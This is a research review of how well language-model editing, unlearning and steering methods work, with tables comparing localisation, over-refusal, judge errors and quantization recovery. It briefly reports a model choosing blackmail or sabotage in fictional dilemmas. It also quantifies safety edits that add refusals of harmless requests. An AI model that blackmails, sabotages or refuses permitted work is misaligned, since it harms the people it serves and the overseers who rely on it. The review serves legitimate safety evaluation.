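Lee and colleagues ran that test with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used 10% of the questions as the forget set and the rest as the retain set, and worked with chat versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the MLP value vectors across the whole model and trained only those on the forget set.
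3. They tried to remove the new facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%, with everything else frozen.

Step 2 changes only the planted vectors, so an edit at the true location could undo the planting exactly by restoring those vectors to their old values.

Lee and colleagues used four training objectives. WGA and NPO make the forget answers less likely, DPO teaches the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and RMU works as described above. Each objective can increase forgetting by damaging the model more, so comparing single results would be unfair. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights from before unlearning with those from after it, in 20 steps, and measured forgetting and retention for every blend.

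The measure of memory, *extraction strength*, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, the strength is 0.8. The table gives the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, where a higher number means a better trade-off.

| Objective | LLaMA, planted vectors | LLaMA, random vectors | OLMo, planted vectors | OLMo, random vectors |
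|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Editing the planted vectors gave the better average in four of the eight comparisons. It also gave the better average in five of eight on a second measure, forgetting quality when the model keeps 95% of its utility. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (smallest p = 0.31).

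With only five random seeds, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the locations are equally good. But a large benefit seems unlikely, because the choice of location changed the average area by at most 0.007, while the choice of objective changed it by about 0.13 in LLaMA and 0.20 in OLMo. A smaller test on synthetic personal records also found little difference, with 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for random ones (p = 0.44).

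The objectives might be the problem, since most of them score only the model's final output and don't reward restoring the old weights. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target in LLaMA, training the chosen vectors to make every MLP block's output match its output before the planting. Random vectors could be trained to do this about as well as the planted ones.

For example, suppose the planting added (0, 3) to the value vector of a neuron whose activation is 1 on questions about a certain author. If another neuron also has an activation of 1 on those questions, subtracting (0, 3) from its value vector restores the block's original output. The output will still differ from the original on texts where only one of the two neurons is active, but an editor who can adjust about 1,400 vectors per layer can reduce such errors by combining changes to many neurons.

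Within the same layers, it made no measurable difference whether an edit changed the vectors that held the facts. The experiment provides little evidence about which layers to edit. Both sets of vectors were random samples from the whole model, so each layer contained roughly equal numbers of planted and control vectors.

### Selectors that did no better than chance

Lee and colleagues also tested three existing selectors on models that had learned the TOFU facts through ordinary training of all their weights. Activations multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. MemFlex selects for large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from those on the retain set. WAGLE multiplies weight by gradient and corrects for effects on retained knowledge. For each selector, they applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors.

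| Selector | LLaMA | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

All three did worse than random choice in both models on both measures. WAGLE's result in LLaMA is less clear than the ranking suggests. In follow-up tests with 5% of the vectors or with RMU, WAGLE beat random choice by 0.005 on the area but was still behind on the second measure. In another follow-up, WAGLE's original procedure, which scores single weights, also did slightly worse than random choice. But that procedure edits 80% of the weights, so the selected and random sets must have shared most of their weights. It is safer to conclude that these selectors had no reliable advantage than that they were harmful.

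*CLUE* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that unlearning methods with a localisation step preserve a model's other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune without one. But the methods it compares also differ in how they change the weights, and editing fewer weights may limit the damage even if they are chosen at random. Lee and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems by keeping the objective and the number of vectors the same.

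Evidence from image classifiers is similar. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared a gradient-based mask with random masks of equal size on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. How much of a forgotten class could be recovered differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points between the two kinds of mask. The paper used an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen limit and so provides stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference.

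Its second argument doesn't work. The paper notes that the selected mask overlaps an independent random mask by r/(2 − r), where r is the share of weights selected, and treats this as confirmation. But any mask of that size would have the same expected overlap, however well it was chosen.

### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted information at a finer scale. Their LACUNA testbed consists of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters that have learned the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, individually scattered through the model. Training on texts about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while training on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text could change all the weights. Three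 groups form the forget set and the other three form the retain set, so the true forget mask covers 15% of the eligible weights.

Boglioni and colleagues then measured whether unlearning changed the right weights. They scored each weight by the size or direction of its change. *Localisation precision* is the probability that a random weight from the forget mask scores higher than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scoring rules and reported the most favourable one for each method.

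They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that trains all the weights. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which receives the true forget mask and can change only the weights in it. The table covers email addresses. "Remembered" is the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicts.

| Model and method | Precision | Forget set remembered | Retain set remembered | Change in MMLU, points |
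|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad has high precision because it is designed to change only the planted weights. The other methods had near-chance precision, yet SimNPO still removed most of the email addresses while spreading its changes almost evenly over planted and unplanted weights. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on every measure in the table except precision. However, the table omits the probability of the complete retained answers, which fell almost to zero with MemFlex but was 99.9% with OracleGrad.

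Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether further training would bring back the forgotten data. They trained the unlearned models on details of other people, then prompted each model 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted how many people's details it revealed at least once. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed a large share of the email addresses, those edited with SimNPO revealed fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad revealed the fewest. The researchers see this as a sign that precise edits erase information, while imprecise ones only hide it.

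Results for the other fields weaken that interpretation. SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers from the attack as well as the oracle did, even though its precision was near chance. After editing with MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. However, the larger model leaked much less in general, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may be too weak at that size.

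### The missing random mask

OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in the location it edits. Its objective, Gradient Difference, makes the forget answers less likely while continuing ordinary training on the retain answers. SimNPO uses a different formula for forgetting. After separate tuning on the 1B model, SimNPO also weighted forgetting 300 times as heavily as retention, compared with 5 times for OracleGrad. That could explain why SimNPO damaged the 1B model's general ability more.

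Boglioni and colleagues do not report results for Gradient Difference on a random mask of the same size or on all the weights. Without these controls, we can't tell whether the oracle's lower leakage comes from its objective, from editing only 15% of the weights, or from editing the right 15%.

A fair random mask should also draw only from weights that belong to none of the six groups. The true forget mask excludes every weight reserved for the people in the retain set, so the oracle can't overwrite their data directly. An ordinary random mask would include some of those weights. Lee and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their retained facts came from training all the weights.

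| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted location | 10% of value vectors | 15% of individual weights |
| Same objective in the right and wrong places | Yes | No |
| Forgetting and retention after the edit | Measured | Measured |
| Return of the data after further training | Not measured | Measured |

The two sets of results can both be correct. In the arithmetic example, subtracting (0, 3) from a second value vector hides the planted change but leaves it in place. If later training moves the second vector by (0, 1), part of the planted information returns. If (0, 3) is instead removed from the original vector, no planted information remains to return. The true location could therefore affect how long forgetting lasts, even if it doesn't affect how well a model forgets at first.

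That explanation is plausible but untested. Gradient Difference rewards any change that makes the forget answers unlikely, so an edit confined to the planted weights may not remove the information. It could give those weights new values that suppress an answer instead of restoring their old ones. A high precision score doesn't rule this out, because a method can score high just by making large changes inside the mask. A more direct test would apply Boglioni and colleagues' attack to both of Lee and colleagues' edited models, which differ only in the location of the edit.

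### Locating a mechanism instead of an output effect

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied facts that models had learned in ordinary training, so they had no planted answer to check against. They argue that the location of an edit matters if researchers use the right criterion to choose it. Methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching favour components with a strong effect on the output. Those components may only retrieve a fact that earlier layers have already looked up, and the model could retrieve it by another route if the question were worded differently.

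Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the lookup itself. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained linear probes on the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to forget or replace the facts.

In one test, the edit was meant to make the model forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about those players, with the original prompt and with multiple-choice questions that offered four sports.

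| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

Locating the lookup clearly worked better than attribution patching, which stopped the model from giving the answer to the original prompt but not from picking it in multiple choice. The advantage over training all the MLPs or the whole model is much smaller. A model that knew nothing about the players would get about 25% of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and those two baselines had already brought the score close to that. After the edit that located the lookup, the model scored 11%, which means it was avoiding the right answer. That isn't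 necessarily more complete forgetting.

We can't use the random baseline to judge whether the location mattered, because that edit barely worked. The model still gave the correct sport 95.2% of the time, even on the prompt used for training. Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing, although they found that the best rate depended strongly on which components they trained. Editing a random set with a learning rate tuned for it might have worked much better.

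Other tests favoured the lookup MLPs more strongly. When Guo and colleagues replaced individual athletes' sports with false ones, the new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often with lookup edits than with the other methods in their main comparison. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after a lookup edit and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. However, the paper's appendix describes the baselines that trained all weights, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs as "competitive" in this test, so the large gap between the two ways of locating facts doesn't show that locating them works much better than skipping that step.

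Guo and colleagues also used probes to check whether the edited models still represented the old answers. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup MLPs reduced the probes' accuracy the most. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an edit to a late layer can't change the activations in earlier layers on the same prompt, so probe results there stay the same.

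These results needn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding. Guo and colleagues compared whole components, many of them in different layers, while Lee and colleagues compared vectors scattered through the same layers. It may matter whether an edit comes before or after the model looks up a fact, even if many sets of vectors at the same stage would work equally well.

### Are planted facts like learned behaviours?

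Researchers know where planted information is because they made the model learn it in an unusual way, by training only selected parameters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models trained without such restrictions. They chose 10% of the value vectors partly because training them worked about as well as training everything. Boglioni and colleagues found that their models couldn't reliably memorise the personal data with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. Even with 5%, the models memorised less than when all weights could change, which suggests that unrestricted training would have spread the data more widely.

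A planted location is also arbitrary. Before Lee and colleagues began training, the planted vectors were no better suited to holding facts about authors than any others. This makes the experiment clean, because the two sets differ systematically only in which one received the facts. But ordinary training might put information where the surrounding network can best use it. The true location could then be an unusually good place to edit, and experiments with random locations would not show this advantage.

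Natural capabilities, however, may have no sharp location to find. Das and Roy ranked modules by their causal effect on answers to dangerous questions. The top 20% accounted for 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini, and the rest was spread over a long tail of modules. These figures describe the modules' activations, not stored weights, so they aren't directly comparable with a planted mask, but they are consistent with a capability that is concentrated in some modules and also present in others.

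Ordinary training can produce some concentration. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) proved this for a simplified attention model with three heads and two tasks that make conflicting use of the same input. Training put the conflicting feature into particular heads, and removing such a head improved one task while harming the other. In real models, they found sets of up to three heads whose removal improved performance on new examples. The largest gain was in the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The proof doesn't establish that the same process caused these gains, and Nguyen and colleagues note that removing a head doesn't reveal what it computes.

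Editing the true location of refusal or sycophancy could also damage the model's other abilities more than editing the location of a planted fact. An invented person's phone number has little connection to anything else the model knows, but the weights that support sycophancy may also help it accept legitimate corrections.

Researchers could study this by planting behaviours instead of facts. Cloud and colleagues did so in a simple game, where an agent learned to walk to two kinds of square, called diamond and ghost. They routed the training for each kind to a separate module, and removing the ghost module steered the agent toward diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. Repeating Lee and colleagues' comparison on a language model with a planted habit of refusing would test whether knowing the true location helps change the kind of behaviour that safety edits target.

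## How can one tell that the edited model is better overall?

An edit can be worth using even if nobody knows where the original behaviour was located. A developer needs to know whether the edited model serves its users better than the original does, and better than a model changed in a simpler way. Comparisons with random edits can't settle this, because an edit can outperform all of them and still make the model refuse too many harmless requests, or it can stop working after the model's next update.

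### A million requests

Kasliwal and colleagues' masked crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 1.2% to 2.6%. The first increase is about 30 times the second in percentage points, but most real requests are harmless. If these rates held for a service that received a million requests, 1% of them harmful, the edited model would refuse about 4,100 more harmful requests and about 13,900 more harmless ones than the original.

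| | Requests | Refused before | Refused after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 4,220 | 8,360 | +4,140 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 11,880 | 25,740 | +13,860 |

The edit adds more than three wrong refusals for every right one. That may still be a good bargain, since helping with a crime usually does more damage than failing to help with a recipe. Let π be the harmful share of requests, H the damage from answering a harmful request and C the damage from refusing a harmless one. The edit is an improvement if

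π × 0.414 × H > (1 − π) × 0.014 × C

With π at 1%, the masked edit makes the model better overall only if H is more than about 3.35 times C. If the two mistakes were equally bad, that edit would break even when 3.3% of requests were harmful. The unmasked edit refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones. With π at 1%, it would add 4,380 right refusals and 140,580 wrong ones. Choosing it over the masked edit would mean 528 extra wrong refusals for each extra right one.

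Benchmark rates may not hold in real traffic. The test had 500 harmless prompts, so each one represents 1,980 requests, and the figure of 13,860 comes from seven additional refusals. Two more or two fewer would change it by 3,960, almost as much as the whole gain. The harmless prompts were also general instructions, whereas real users ask about medicines, locks and murder mysteries, and in the refusal audit, edited models refused many more harmless requests of this kind. Real harmful requests cover more than crime, and a user who is refused can reword the request. A developer could get better estimates by running both models on a sample of the service's own requests.

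### Comparing edits at the same operating point

Increasing the strength of an edit usually makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Testing two edits at one strength each therefore shows which is better only if one of them does better on both measures. Otherwise, a fair comparison sets the strengths so that the edits match on one measure, such as refusals of harmless requests, and compares them on the other.

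Results for Gemma-3-4B show how much this matters. Kasliwal and colleagues reported their unrestricted LoRA edit mainly at a strength of 1.5, but we can estimate its refusal rate at the masked edit's level of over-refusal by interpolating linearly between their results at the two nearest strengths. The table gives over-refusal in brackets.

| Prompts | Masked edit | Unrestricted, strength 1.5 | Unrestricted, at the masked edit's over-refusal |
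|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 90.8% (2.8%) | 96.0% (7.8%) | 84.9% |
| Hate | 91.0% (1.2%) | 92.4% (1.4%) | 89.4% |
| Health | 52.2% (9.6%) | 89.0% (40.2%) | 53.5% |
| Legal | 36.8% (11.2%) | 81.8% (34.4%) | 38.7% |
| Sexual | 74.2% (3.2%) | 99.0% (32.2%) | 78.0% |

At a strength of 1.5, the unrestricted edit looks too risky in three of the five categories. When the two edits are compared at equal over-refusal, the masked edit is well ahead on crime, and the two are within four points of each other in the other four categories. The estimated rates can be achieved using only strengths that were tested. For health prompts, a service could get these rates on average by sending a random 15% of requests to the model edited at strength 1.5 and the rest to the one edited at 1.0.

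Researchers should choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another. Otherwise, lucky scores can inflate the result, as they may have in the refusal audit. Kasliwal and colleagues write that they tuned every method on held-out validation prompts, but their description of the data lists only training and test prompts.

Researchers should also repeat training with several random seeds. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, enough to easily hide or create a 3-point advantage. Averaging five runs of each edit reduces that standard deviation to about 3 points.

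### Does the judge count real refusals?

Kasliwal and colleagues limited replies to 50 tokens and ran each one through a small classifier trained to recognise refusals. A Llama model then checked only the replies that the classifier had not marked as refusals, so this second check could add to the refusal count but could not correct replies wrongly marked as refusals.

This is a concern because the edit trains the model on refusal openings. A reply that begins "I must politely decline" and then gives the instructions anyway would probably count as a refusal, and the token limit could cut off the instructions. There is no evidence that this happened often. With a different classifier, the increases on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak were also large, from 0.0% to between 33.0% and 88.6% in Gemma-3-4B. But a second classifier can't detect instructions that the token limit cut off.

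The effect of a judge's mistakes can be calculated. Let r be the true refusal rate, a the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and b the share of other replies that it mistakes for refusals. Then

measured rate = a × r + b × (1 − r)

Suppose a is 1, and an edit leaves the true refusal rate at 40% but makes the model apologise more, which raises b from 0.02 to 0.10. The measured rate then rises from 41.2% to 46.0%. Low rates are especially sensitive to b. When b is 0.02, a model that never refuses harmless requests appears to refuse 2% of them.

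*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that such errors occur. Apologetic or wordy answers shifted the verdicts of language models acting as safety judges, which can make two equally safe models look different. Even a judge that agreed well with people could be misled, because most sets of human ratings don't control for such wording. The paper suggests asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation or hate. For a particular edit, people could also label a sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and use the labels to estimate a and b separately for each model.

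### When the test is too easy

Easy tests can overstate how well fact edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods. ROME, MEMIT, MEND and FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) change existing weights, while GRACE and WISE store new facts in added modules. For each question that Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered wrongly, they edited in the right answer and asked again. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

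Average success also fell on ZsRE, an older benchmark, from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the method of testing changed, so the new questions weren't the main reason for the drop. Yang and colleagues then examined the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table orders their results so that each row adds one more realistic feature to the test.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
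|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in the edit | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model builds on its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge decides whether the answer is right | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The older tests used teacher forcing: the model received the correct earlier tokens of the answer before predicting each next one, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. These tests also gave credit for matching part of an answer, and cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut-off, one edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then kept repeating his name. A strict judge may mark such an answer as wrong, so the last row could understate how many facts the edits changed, but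 it is still closer to what a user would see.

Multiple-choice tests of steering have a similar problem. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied activation steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, without editing its weights, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. One steering vector was meant to make the model accept changes to its programming. The steered model chose "Yes" from two options when asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

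A single answer can also make successful steering look like a failure. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward short-sighted choices and asked it to complete a sentence about having a new car now or a better one next year. It chose to wait. But the word "latter", which led to that answer, had a probability of 0.39, while "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had 0.55. With random sampling, the model would have started a short-sighted answer more than half the time.

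They recommend testing in open-ended contexts, taking the model's probabilities into account, using a measure that is comparable across behaviours, and always including the unsteered model for comparison. Their own test compares the probabilities of prepared answers to 50 prompts for each behaviour. Inference-Time Intervention made true answers more likely and false ones less likely, as intended, but the vector for accepting changes did not make the desired answers more likely. However, GPT-4 wrote the prepared answers, and Llama might never have produced them, so the test still doesn't directly measure what the steered model writes.

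Training can also fit a test too closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The researchers trained it with ordinary fine-tuning, not masked edits. Examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced the average misconduct rate from 22% to 15%, and examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

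Training on a different dataset, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better in an audit. The same comparison would be useful for parameter edits. A developer who derives an edit from one kind of prompt should test it on situations they didn't have in mind when choosing the weights.

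### Effects on other behaviours

Most studies of parameter edits check for side effects with tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest that these may be the wrong tests for this. They applied five methods of activation steering, but no weight edits, to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, invent fewer facts or show less bias, and measured the effects with 18 datasets covering nine safety-related areas.

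They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the steering achieved:

effectiveness = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An increase from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. For side effects, they squared the change on each other dataset, averaged the squares and took the square root. This measure, which they call entanglement, gives large changes more weight but counts an accidental improvement the same as an equally large decline.

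Reasoning was hardly affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Scores on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, fell most, by up to 76%. Reducing refusals lowered scores on common-sense morality by up to 26%. Steering against invented facts shifted the models' political answers by anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left.

Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that changed a model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and invented facts, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target reduced these side effects, except for bias, where the check for resemblance triggered too often.

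The sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to parameter edits, and the refusal experiments steered models in the opposite direction from an edit meant to make a model safer. But the tests would work just as well on an edited model. Parameter edits can also weaken a model's safeguards, intentionally or not.

A model may also score well on a broad behaviour without being precisely controllable. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with activation steering, again without weight edits. It set goals at three levels of detail, such as being more repetitive, restating each point immediately in other words, and including the characters "(i.e.,". A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for meeting the goal, following the user's instructions and fluency. The paper combined these using the harmonic mean, which one bad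 score lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, but their harmonic mean is 2.

| Gemma-2-9B | Broad goal | Most specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.94 | 1.72 |

Prompting scored about 3 at every level. Its advantage on the most specific goals is unsurprising, because a prompt can contain the required characters. But the result shows why prompting should be one of the baselines, since an edit can clearly improve on the original model and still do no better than a sentence of instructions.

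With stronger steering, the replies generally expressed the goal more clearly, but past a certain point they became less fluent and followed the user's instructions less well, so a moderate strength was best. Xu and colleagues rightly chose the strength on separate data, but they had only five validation prompts for each goal, so some of their choices may have been poor.

### Will the improvement last?

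Developers continue to change models after an edit, and the edited behaviour may not survive further training. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning brought back refusals and long answers. Broader training can have more durable effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. In a separate project, AI agents developed ways to reduce alignment failures, but Anthropic says it didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

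Later edits can do as much damage as later training. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 fact edits one after another, FT-M's average success fell to 40.5%, and the other methods averaged 9.3%. ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models. In a smaller test, they used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20. The first batch's success rate was high initially but dropped sharply as they added the others.

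Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, can undo an edit without any further training. A common 4-bit format, NF4, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Suppose two neighboring levels, after scaling, are 0.010 and 0.011. A weight of 0.0102 rounds to 0.010. If an edit raises the weight to 0.0104, it still rounds to 0.010 and the change disappears. If the edit raises it to 0.0107, it rounds to 0.011.

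Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (*Forgetting That Sticks*, 2026) tested whether models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge regained it when compressed to 4 bits. They cite an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83%. They found that existing unlearning methods changed weights by 47 to 828 times less than the smallest gap between the values a 4-bit weight can take, and argue that rounding erases these changes.

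Quantization needn't destroy every edit made of small changes. If every weight moves by a hundredth of a quantization step, about 1% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full step. The average change is therefore about the same as before quantization, though much noisier. In a model with 8 billion weights, about 80 million weights would change. Quantization may still destroy an edit that depends on a precise combination of small changes.

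Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, uses EAP-IG to choose MLP blocks and trains them to forget. It then enlarges every small change to the size of NF4's narrowest step. They say this guarantees that the edit survives quantization, but NF4's steps are wider for larger weights, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every weight. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a four-option test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

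| Model and subject | Method | Original | After unlearning | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | NPO | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | MANSU | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | SimNPO | 53.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | MANSU | 53.7% | 49.7% | 46.4% |

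Quantization can reverse unlearning, but the extent varies. It reversed half of SimNPO's effect on Qwen's knowledge of cybersecurity, but only a tenth of gradient ascent's effect on Llama's knowledge of biology. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget answers less likely, had also reduced Llama's general knowledge to the level of guessing. NPO's effect on Llama survived quantization completely and was almost as large as MANSU's, although the paper describes it as half as large. MANSU had little effect on Qwen's knowledge of cybersecurity even before quantization.

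Enlarging the small changes also seems less important than the theory implies. Without that step, MANSU had a smaller effect on Llama's knowledge of biology, but the effect survived quantization, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 50.5% after.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that quantization strengthens MANSU's edit because accuracy dropped further, from 43.0% to 39.0%. But they don't report the original model's accuracy after quantization, on the grounds that there was nothing to recover. Quantization can lower any model's accuracy, so some or all of the drop might have happened without the edit. A better test would quantize both the original and the edited model, then check whether the difference in accuracy between them is as large as before.
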